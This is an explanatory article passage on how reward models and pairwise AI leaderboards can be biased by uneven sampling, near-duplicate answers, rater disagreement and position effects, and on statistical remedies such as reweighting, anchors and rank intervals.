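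Here r is the reward for an answer to the prompt. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is one unit higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 if it is one unit lower. Minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry scores that make the votes most probable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

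The comparison design consists of the distribution from which the answers are sampled and the choice of annotators, and either can be narrow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English and from 115 annotators.

Reward models are also trained on a sparser comparison graph than leaderboards use. Nearly every sampled answer is new, so it may appear in only one comparison. The graph then consists mostly of isolated pairs, and rewards are comparable across pairs only because the model learns to give similar answers similar scores.

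### What the fit does when raters disagree

Even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled choices of a group generally don't. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B with odds of 9 to 1 and B to C with the same odds, so they prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1. The other half have no preference. Overall, A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C just as often. Multiplying the odds for these two pairs predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, but the true rate is 74%. No set of rewards fits all three rates, so the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair appears.

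Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in an ideal case, this compromise ranks answers by their Borda scores, except that each opponent counts in proportion to how often it is sampled. The ideal case assumes unlimited votes, a reward model that can assign any reward to each answer, and pairs whose two answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. The proof uses the fitting condition that each answer's predicted win rate against a randomly sampled opponent equals its actual win rate.

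In a real reward model, rewards can't vary independently because the same parameters determine all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute a weighted sum of an answer's features, where the features are fixed and the weights are adjustable. In some cases, such a model gives answer 1 a lower reward than answer 2 even though every annotator prefers answer 1. This can happen because the weights are fitted mainly to the differences that matter most across the whole dataset.

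### How copying one answer changes the winner

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which a clone changes which answer comes first. Three groups of people judge answers a, b and c. Each column gives one group's odds, so people in group 1 choose a over b with odds of 100 to 10.

| Answer | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
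| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Averaging over the groups gives the overall win rates:

- a beats b: 0.4 × 100/110 + 0.3 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/101 = 0.64
- a beats c: 0.4 × 100/101 + 0.3 × 10/110 + 0.3 × 1/11 = 0.45
- b beats c: 0.4 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/101 + 0.3 × 100/110 = 0.64

The majority preferences form a cycle, although each group ranks the answers in a consistent order. Each answer's rank depends on the sum of its chances of beating each of the others, calculated first without an exact copy of c and then with one.

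| Answer | Sum without the copy | Sum with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.64 + 0.45 = 1.09 | 0.64 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.54 |
| b | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 | 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.64 |
| c | 0.55 + 0.36 = 0.91 | 0.55 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 1.41 |

Adding the copy moves b ahead of a into first place. Nobody's preferences have changed, but b now has two opponents that it usually beats. Sampling c more often has the same effect. In this example, b overtakes a once c makes up more than about 42% of the sampled answers.

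Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's sampled answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, with many paraphrases of each. The number of paraphrases depends on how the model samples, so it is weak evidence of what people prefer.

The copy moves a from about 21 rating points ahead of b to 17 points behind. That would be a modest shift on a leaderboard, but training can magnify it. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal result of training is

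new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a penalty of 0.05, which makes k equal to 20. If training reached this ideal, the odds of giving a rather than b would rise 11-fold without the copy and fall 7-fold with it.

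Taking a majority vote before fitting the reward model doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers do this, replacing split votes with the majority's choice, and that the model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example, the three answers tie with one win each, but after the copy is added, b has two wins and comes first again.

### Giving near-duplicates less weight

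Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how different it is from the rest. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

If a, b and c each have a weight of one third, adding an exact copy of c splits c's weight between the two versions, giving each one sixth. Together they count as much against a and b as c did alone, so a stays first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy also has little effect if it is close enough to the original.

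The proof assumes that people's preferences change smoothly across the space of answers and that every pair has enough votes to reveal its true win rate. Real answers often appear in only one comparison each, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first. Halpern and colleagues add that the result depends on how the developer represents the answers, measures distance and sets the limits of the space. These choices define a new target population, in which each region of the space is weighted by its size, even if users would rarely see answers from it.

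Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the repair with a small experiment. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of annotator with different tastes. The ordinary reward model gave romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, it gave art the highest. The weighted version's rewards barely changed. The experiment used one question and simulated annotators, and the researchers note that it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

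### How much satisfaction can be lost?

Pairwise votes don't fully measure how strongly people feel. Suppose that in one population, everyone prefers b to a with odds of 2 to 1. In another, half the people prefer b with odds of 1,000 to 1, and the other half prefer a with odds of about 2 to 1. In both populations a wins one third of the votes, but b's average lead is about 120 rating points in the first and 540 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use populations like these to prove that no method can always recover people's average rewards from pairwise votes.

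Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to β times the utilities. A larger β means people choose their preferred answer more reliably. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

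Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with two other training methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model, and in this analysis it has the same distortion as RLHF. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in a direct vote, instead of giving each answer a single score.

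The table shows their results for unlimited votes. The last column adds a limit on how far the trained model may move from its starting point.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound for some ways of pairing answers |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
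| Best possible with one vote per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). If a person would choose their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The upper bound for RLHF with no limit on movement is the square of that bound, or about 5.5.

The exponential case shows what uneven sampling can do. One version has β = 4.6 and three answers, a, b and c. For 95% of people, a has a utility of 0.22, b has 0 and c has 1. For the other 5%, b has a utility of 1, while a and c have 0. In a direct vote between a and b, 70% would choose a, and a's average utility is about four times b's.

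Suppose c makes up 98% of the sampled answers, so a and b almost always face c. Then b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c and a wins 5.1%, because the minority strongly prefers b. The reward model therefore gives b a higher reward than a. This would be harmless if training could make the model answer c. But if the starting model almost never writes c and the limit keeps it that way, the trained model has to answer a or b, and training favors b.

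The bound disappears for some designs in which the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues extend this warning to Chatbot Arena, because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for some combination of pairing rule and population, but the theorem doesn't give an estimate of the loss under Arena's actual rule.

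Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any sampling rule that gives every pair some chance of appearing. An uneven rule only increases the number of votes it needs. However, Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer can affect the ideal mix, although exact copies don't.

### Different answers for different groups

A single mix of answers can satisfy people well on average but serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to cases where a user's group memberships are known. Its method, GLHF, learns from one vote per person and can give different groups different mixes of answers, even when the groups overlap.

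GLHF provably approaches the same distortion bound, 2.34 in the example, for every listed group at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix for that group. If nearly all members share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

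The sampling rule affects how many votes GLHF needs. GLHF can compare random pairs of answers, or compare an answer from its current mix with a random alternative. With ten possible answers, the second rule reduces one factor in the guaranteed number of votes from 45 to 9. Both rules give the same bound on distortion.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one vote per person. They then measured satisfaction directly from ratings they had held back. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. That group could therefore have been 28% more satisfied under its own best mix than under ordinary Nash learning, a loss well below the theoretical worst case. A second study used six answers to one question, but a language model supplied the ratings.

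### When the right answers are never compared

A preference can't affect the reward if the sampled answers never differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people would prefer a religious reply and others a secular one. If the model always writes secular replies, the votes can't show this disagreement. Reweighting the existing votes doesn't supply the missing comparison, just as it doesn't supply a missing link in a leaderboard.

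To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four sampled answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values.

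They then trained language models on three versions of the same dataset, which differed only in the source of the answers: a single model, 21 models, or a single model asked for four deliberately diverse answers. GPT-4o chose the winners according to a specified value, such as traditional or secular, and judged the trained models by the same value.

With ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the original model about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 models, so they had learned little. Their win rate rose to about 70–90% when the answers were deliberately diverse. This is strong evidence that the choice of answers limits what models can learn from training. However, a language model judged the answers, and the researchers tested the trained language models rather than a separately fitted reward model.

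### Do fresh comparisons help?

A reward model's training data can also go out of date. The first votes are on answers from the starting model. Training then changes the answers that model writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything it has learned from. *On-policy* comparisons avoid this mismatch by using answers from the current version of the model, while *off-policy* comparisons use answers from an older version or another model.

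Ackermann and colleagues describe the problem as one of misspecification, where the reward model that best fits the old answers generally differs from the one that best fits the new answers. In a simple simulation with a known true reward, they measured the reward model's accuracy directly and found that it fell quickly on new samples as training moved away from the starting point.

Their repair reuses the old votes, weighting each pair by how much more likely the new model is to write both answers:

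weight = (new probability of answer 1 × new probability of answer 2) / (old probability of answer 1 × old probability of answer 2)

If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write each answer, the vote counts nine times as much. But this weighting can't recover answers that the old model wrote too rarely to appear in the data.

On a summarisation task, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model judged the summaries in place of humans. A separate test, with one run per method, shows where the improvement came from.

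| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Same reward model, but penalising movement from the latest model instead of the first | 67.5% |
| New penalty, with the reward model refitted once using weights | 68.6% |
| New penalty, with the reward model refitted twice using weights | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the total gain came from changing the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also had to raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which shrinks a million-fold difference to about 1.4%. The experiment therefore supports updating the reward model during training but is weak evidence for the full weighting formula.

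Collecting new votes on the current model's answers is more direct, and it removes the mismatch behind the exponential example, where people mostly compared answers that the starting model almost never wrote. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, so a better guarantee is plausible but unproven.

Experiments with DPO give mixed support for fresh comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that on-policy training outperformed off-policy training and improved steadily from round to round. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found the same advantage for two models that had already been trained to follow instructions. But for Mistral-Base, a model with little such training, pairs written by a much stronger outside model worked better than pairs written by Mistral-Base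 itself.

Mixing the sources may be better still. *AIR* (2025) compared several sources of training pairs, keeping the number of pairs per prompt and the spread of quality differences the same. Pairing the model's own answers with answers from outside models scored 1.38 points higher than using only outside answers, and 2.56 points higher than using only its own. One likely reason is that the model's own answers are often too similar or too weak to teach it much.

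Some ways of sampling from the current model also work better than drawing two answers at random. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) sometimes pair an answer from a version of the model that favours high rewards with one from a version that favours low rewards. They report that this cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40% when a reward model supplied the votes.

These DPO studies measure the quality of the finished language model but don't test whether fresh comparisons remove the effect of clones or bring the rewards closer to people's average preferences. In theory, on-policy sampling still ranks answers by their Borda scores when people disagree, but the opponents now come from the current model. If that model writes many paraphrases of one answer, the new comparisons will include those near-copies.

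### Whose choices does the reward model learn?

Using new answers doesn't change who judges them, and reward models fit some groups' opinions better than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and turned the models' rewards into a distribution over the possible responses. Elle compared these distributions with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

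The seven reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to favour the same groups. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and close to zero for citizenship, at 0.05. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

The reward models share a bias, but this doesn't show that the annotators caused it. The underlying language models could have learned the same opinions from their original training text. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train reward models from the same language model on the same answer pairs, changing only the people who judge the answers.

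## Which designs and checks reduce the bias?

Preventing these biases is usually easier than correcting them later, because many corrections need votes or records that a platform can collect only while it is running the comparisons. The table gives a five-step design.

| Step | Bias it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target population | Scores that fit the voters but mislead the reader | No votes, but the platform must commit to one mix |
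| 2. Give every pair a minimum share of randomly drawn matches | Rankings that depend on the schedule, and pairs with no votes | Fewer votes for close contests, and more weak answers for users |
| 3. Keep a few unchanged anchor models in play as others come and go | Errors in the gap between older and newer models | Votes and computing time spent on outdated models |
| 4. Balance prompt types and answer order within each pair | False gaps from unequal prompts or a favoured position | Almost no votes, but the site must sort each prompt before drawing the pair |
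| 5. Record the probability of each matchup | Too much influence for frequent pairs | Little storage, but wider margins after weighting |

All the other steps depend on the first, because without it an analyst can't tell whether a mix of 80% coding prompts biases the ranking or matches what it should represent.

### How to spend 19,000 votes on 20 models

Suppose a platform has 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and can collect 19,000 votes. An even split gives each pair 100 votes and each model 1,900. If the models are closely matched, the resistance rule gives a 95% margin of ±22 rating points on the gap between any two. The 100 direct votes between those two models alone would give a margin of ±68.

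If the platform cares most about the top of the ranking, it could draw some matches at random from all 190 pairs and assign the rest to the ten pairs among the five leading models. The table compares three plans, again for closely matched models.

| | All votes random | 60% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on each top-five pair | 100 | 820 | 1,540 |
| Votes on every other pair | 100 | 60 | 20 |
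| Matches that include a top-five model | 45% | 67% | 89% |
| Margin within the top five, ordinary fit | ±22 | ±14 | ±11 |
| Margin within the top five, every pair weighted equally | ±22 | ±24 | ±42 |
| Margin within the other fifteen | ±22 | ±28 | ±48 |

Concentrating votes on the leading models helps only if the analyst trusts the Bradley–Terry formula. The ordinary fit then makes full use of the extra votes, and the margin of error within the top five falls from 22 points to 14 or 11. If the formula is wrong, the analyst has to weight all pairs equally. A leading model's results against each of the fifteen weaker models then count as much toward its score as its results against another leader. The margin of error widens because the pairings with weaker models now have few votes.

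The 60% plan seems a reasonable compromise. It measures the win rate between any two leaders directly, to within about 3.4 percentage points, and loses little precision under equal weighting. Users would see a top-five model in two-thirds of their matches instead of fewer than half. The platform could also publish both fits, since a large difference between them would be a sign that the formula doesn't hold.

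### Which models make good anchors?

An *anchor model* stays on the site, unchanged, while other models are added and removed. Suppose that after the first 19,000 votes, the platform replaces 16 of its 20 models with new ones and collects another 19,000 votes, spread evenly. With the four remaining models as anchors, the margin of error on the difference between a retired model and a new one is ±24 points, compared with ±22 for two models in the same round, and with only one anchor it is ±30.

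The stronger reason to use several anchors is that they reduce bias. If the only anchor's provider quietly improves it by 20 points, every new model looks 20 points too weak compared with every retired one. With four anchors, the same change causes an error of about 5 points, and the platform may be able to detect it from the changed anchor's results against the other three. Open-weight models are safer anchors because the platform can keep its own copy. The drawback for users is that 37% of matches would include at least one of the four anchors.

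Anchors don't correct for changes in the public's prompts between rounds. The analyst still has to standardize both rounds to the same mix.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested which models make informative anchors, where an anchor is the one model that all others are compared with. They had language models judge every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, then ranked the models again using only their results against one anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using a mid-ranked anchor, Gemma 3 27B, ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the ranking based on every pair. Using the strongest model, o3, ordered about 21 differently. o3 beat each of the other models on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so its wins gave almost no information about how the others compared.

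The choice of anchor matters less when all the models are also compared with each other. But anchors of middling strength are still better for the same reason, perhaps chosen from the upper half of current models, since newer models will probably be stronger.

### Balancing prompts and answer order

A site can't control what its visitors ask, but it can classify each prompt before choosing which models answer it. One method is to keep a shuffled list of all 190 pairs for each type of prompt and use each pair once before reshuffling. Each list is a balanced incomplete block design. With four equally common types, each pair gets 25 votes per type. This balance protects the overall ranking from false gaps, but a ranking for a single type would have a margin of ±43 points.

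Balancing the order of answers keeps it from favoring either model but shrinks the measured gap between them, so evaluators also need to record the order. Suppose raters would pick the better of two answers 75% of the time if order made no difference, a lead of 191 points, and that appearing first multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 3. The better answer then wins 90% of the time when it comes first, a lead of 382 points, and 50% when it comes second, which is no lead at all. If each order appears half the time, the better answer wins 70% of the time, and its measured lead is 147 points instead of 191.

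*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this shrinkage. For answers of nearly equal quality, a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality falls by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the share of the time the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the share of the time it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and appears only 36% as sensitive as it really is. Adding a position term to the fit restores the full gap, but only if the platform has recorded which answer came first.

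Some of the language models that Liu and colleagues studied as judges were strongly affected by answer order. One picked whichever answer came first in more than 99% of tests that showed it the same two answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, adding the position term moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes. Human voters are probably less affected by order, though Arena found a preference for the left-hand answer in some of its newer votes.

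### Using the recorded probabilities

Recorded probabilities make inverse probability weighting possible even if the schedule changed daily in response to earlier results. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, start from this weighting and add predictions from an AI judge to make up for some of the lost precision. For one pair of models, and with full reliance on the AI judge, their correction amounts to

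win rate = average AI prediction on prompts without votes + weighted average of (human vote − AI prediction) on prompts with votes

For example, suppose the AI judge predicts that A wins 65% of a large set of prompts that nobody has voted on. On the prompts with votes, it predicts 64%, but people prefer A only 58% of the time. The judge overestimates A's win rate there by 6 percentage points, so the corrected win rate is 65% − 6% = 59%. If the judge's predictions closely match human choices, the differences between predictions and votes vary less than the votes themselves, so fewer votes are needed. The method relies less on the judge when its predictions are poor, and in large samples it is at least as precise as using the human votes alone.

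Sargent and colleagues also let the platform reduce its random share as it learns how good the AI judge is. In their synthetic experiments, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. But they prove that the random share can't fall to zero unless the judge is perfect. The corrected ranking still represents only the people who voted.

Platforms can also use known probabilities to decide when to stop collecting votes. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a method that draws prompts with known, nonzero probabilities and stops once the evidence favours one model strongly enough. The method measures the evidence with *e-processes*, running totals that an analyst can check after every vote without raising the risk of naming the wrong winner, a protection that is missing if the platform simply stops when one model is ahead.

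### Does modelling the judges make up for an uneven schedule?

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimate judges' biases and models' abilities together in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. Their statistical model accounts for judges' preferences for answers in one position, longer answers and models from the judge's own company. It uses both numerical scores and pairwise choices, and allows for some judges being stricter than others.

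They simulated 30 models under six schedules:

- *uniform*, where every pair is equally likely
- *Swiss*, which pairs models with similar records
- *stratified*, which groups the models into strata
- *hub*, where the others meet one central model
- *multi-hub*, with several central models
- *popularity*, where some models appear more often than others

The experiment covered three mixes of scores and pairwise choices for each schedule, with 50 trials of each combination. The fitted model recovered the true order better than plain averages in almost every setting. Its advantage was largest under the Swiss, stratified and multi-hub schedules, where the averages stopped improving well before they reached the true order.

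The simulation is weaker evidence for modelling judges than it appears. Its baselines were raw win rates and average scores, so it doesn't separate the gain from adjusting for judges from the gain from adjusting for opponents. A plain Bradley–Terry fit would correct win rates for unequal opponents without any information about judges.

Katoch and colleagues also fitted their model to MT-Bench, where it ordered about one pair in ten differently from a plain fit. They report that the data confirm a preference for the second answer, with an estimate of −0.165, but the printed 95% interval of −0.253 to +0.076 includes zero. A minus sign may be missing, since an upper end of −0.076 would make the interval symmetrical around the estimate. They also found that claude-v1 had appeared second far more often than first. If judges do favour the second answer, this could explain why claude-v1 lost the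 top rank once Liu and colleagues allowed for position.

The largest effect Katoch and colleagues estimated was the GPT-4 judge's preference for models from its own company, at 0.411, or about 71 rating points, but they give no interval for it. Liu and colleagues show that in some designs no analysis can separate this kind of favouritism from real quality, because both would predict exactly the same votes. Using judges from several companies helps avoid this problem.

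### How few votes decide who ranks first?

Readers of a published ranking can't change its design, but if the votes are public they can check how much the result depends on a few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, look for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, delete the most influential votes, and refit the scores to confirm the change. Deleting one vote changes a model's score by roughly

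−(result − predicted chance of winning) / total information in the model's votes

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so unexpected results affect the rankings most. Deleting just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the check to adding votes, reversing votes and removing models. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader in each paper.

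| Data | Results | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both papers confirm each change of leader by refitting. But neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, and the two counts for WebDev Arena differ tenfold. Some of the difference may come from how the papers handle ties.

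A count of two mainly means that the leaders were almost tied. For a model with 5,000 votes against similar opponents, deleting one very surprising loss adds only about 0.13 rating points, while the model's margin of error is nearly 10 points. Random deletions had far less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The leader never changed in the other data sets they tested.

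The percentage of all votes that must be deleted to change the leader is also a poor measure of fragility. By the same formula, erasing Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead in November 2026 would have required deleting about 86 votes. That is 2% of the model's own votes but 0.001% of the votes on the text ranking. Adding millions of votes on other models would lower the second percentage, making the lead look more fragile even though it hadn't changed.

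Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable than Chatbot Arena because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also has only six models, so wider gaps between them could explain its stability just as well. The basketball ranking was nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena, which suggests that careless voters aren't the main cause of the fragility.

Accounting for margins of error makes these reversals harder to produce. When Huang and colleagues used Arena's interval-based ranks, which let models with overlapping intervals share a place, changing the top group took 29 deletions instead of two. Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked at one boundary in each ranking, such as the one between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena. On average, swapping the two models so that their intervals did not overlap took about 13 times as many changes as simply swapping them.

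Deleting the most influential model from Chatbot Arena removed 6.2% of the votes and changed the rank of 28 others, one of them by ten places. Many of these changes were probably between nearly tied models, but they show why a platform should publish how retiring a model changes the ranking.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend using such results as a reason to delay an update or collect more votes, not as proof that the data are bad. A manipulator can use the same calculations to choose which votes to add. A ranking can pass the check easily and still be biased. In the earlier example where A's supporters voted more often than B's, A won 600 votes to 400. Erasing that false lead would require deleting 200 votes, or 20% of the total.

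### Intervals for ranks

Most readers look at a model's rank, so a ranking should state how uncertain the ranks are. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build an interval for a model's rank by counting the rivals that are clearly better or worse:

1. Test whether each rival is better than the model, and separately whether each is worse.
2. Set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. With 19 rivals, the smallest p-value in each direction must be below 0.025/19, the next below 0.025/18, and so on until one fails.
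3. The best possible rank is one plus the number of clearly better rivals. The worst is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

If 2 of 19 rivals are clearly better than a model and 12 are clearly worse, its rank lies between 3 and 8. In the even 19,000-vote design, the first test in each direction requires a gap of about 33 points, and the last requires 22. Arena's rule, which checks whether individual intervals overlap, would require a gap of about 30 points here, so it would often give a similar result, though without the same guarantee.

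Resampling the data many times and recording the range of ranks each model receives is less reliable than using corrected tests. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these ranges contained the true ranks 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for the corrected tests. Their experiments used benchmark scores, but they explain that the method also works for pairwise votes.

An interval for one model chosen in advance isn't enough to support a claim about whichever model comes first. Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore distinguish intervals for a single model from *simultaneous* intervals, which must all be right at once. With 20 models, a single model's interval involves 19 comparisons, while simultaneous intervals involve 190. If the analyst divides the error rate by the number of comparisons, the gap needed in the even design rises from 33 points to 40.

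The resulting intervals can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, the leader of Arena's mathematics ranking had a rank interval from 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) offers a simpler presentation that labels each model as certainly in the top K, certainly outside it, or unresolved.

Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a model's rank on an untested task. With 19 tasks, for instance, the predicted interval might run from the second-smallest lower end of the model's 19 rank intervals to the second-largest upper end. If each task's interval contains the model's true rank 95% of the time, the combined interval covers the rank on a new task at least 75% of the time. This guarantee requires the new task to come from the same population as the old ones, so it doesn't apply if the old tasks are everyday chat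 and the new one is medical advice.

### A set of winners instead of one order

When preferences are circular or differ between groups, ranking the models in a single order can lose more information than it conveys. A *maximal lottery* instead gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least half of its votes, on average, against any opponent. It applies the idea behind Nash learning to whole AI models.

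For rock, paper and scissors, the lottery gives each option a probability of one third. The uneven schedule of 800, 100 and 100 matches doesn't change this, because the lottery depends on each pair's win rate, not how often the pair met. If one model beats every other head to head, it gets a probability of 100%. In Xing's example that model is A, even though B has a higher Borda score. Adding an exact copy of rock splits rock's third between the two copies and doesn't change the probabilities of paper and scissors.

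*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in the mix of users can change the lottery sharply. In its example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Within each group, users split 80% to 20% on every pair. If 51% of users speak English, model 1 gets all the probability in the lottery. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%.

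Their remedy, a *robust lottery*, maximizes the worst win rate over a range of possible group mixes. If the mix could be anything, the robust lottery in this example picks model 1 with probability two-thirds and model 2 with probability one-third. It wins at least 40% of votes in either group against any opponent. Always choosing model 1 would win only 20% of the Spanish speakers' votes against model 3. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding weaker copies of a model doesn't take any probability away from the others.

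In a test on Arena votes grouped by prompt language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust version divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust version raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones.

The main objection to a maximal lottery is that it doesn't produce a full ranking. Most models get a probability of zero, so the result doesn't show how they compare with each other, and a model with 60% isn't twice as good as one with 30%. Khalaf and colleagues also treat models that were never compared as evenly matched. In the chain of X, Y and Z, a maximal lottery may then give Z up to 25%, even though Z lost 240 of its 300 votes. The method therefore needs the minimum random share as much as a Bradley–Terry ranking does.

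*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a ranking but changes what its top places represent. It calls a top-k list *locally stable* if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry ranks them a to f, so the top three are a, b and c. But 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three, so the list isn't locally stable.

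The paper also constructs a second population in which every pair has exactly the same win rate as in the first, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three are a good choice. No method based only on pairwise win rates can distinguish the two populations, however many votes it has. To tell them apart, the platform needs several votes from each person and a record of which votes came from the same person.

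Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithms guarantee stability only up to a constant factor. For a list of k models, the share of users who prefer some outside model to every model on the list is at most about 16/k. For the top k models in a full ranking, the best bound is about 64/k, which guarantees nothing unless k is more than 64. In a simulation of 20 models, with users' preferences based on Arena's rankings for 20 types of prompt, the algorithms kept every top-k list stable. The Bradley–Terry ranking's top-4 and top-5 lists were unstable when users within each type largely agreed.

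Such a ranking is harder to interpret than a league table, because a model can rank high by serving a large minority well. In the example, f could belong in the top three despite losing 60–40 to every other model. The number of comparisons needed per user also grows roughly in proportion to k. The method has to choose these comparisons as the user answers, so it can't use votes that a platform has already collected.

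### What can existing votes repair?

An analyst can correct a known imbalance if the platform recorded its cause and every important combination has some votes. Otherwise, they need to collect new data.

| Problem | Repair with existing votes | When only new data will do |
|---|---|---|
| Some pairs met too often | Weight the pairs equally | A pair has no votes, or very few |
| Pairs met on different prompts | Standardize each pair to one mix | Nobody recorded the topic, or a pair has no votes on it |
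| Raters favour one position | Add a position term | Nobody recorded the order, or it never varied |
| Voters differ from the target population | Reweight by group | A group is absent, or the important trait is unknown |
| Adaptive matchups exaggerated the gaps | Replay the schedule with the bootstrap | Nobody recorded the scheduling rule |
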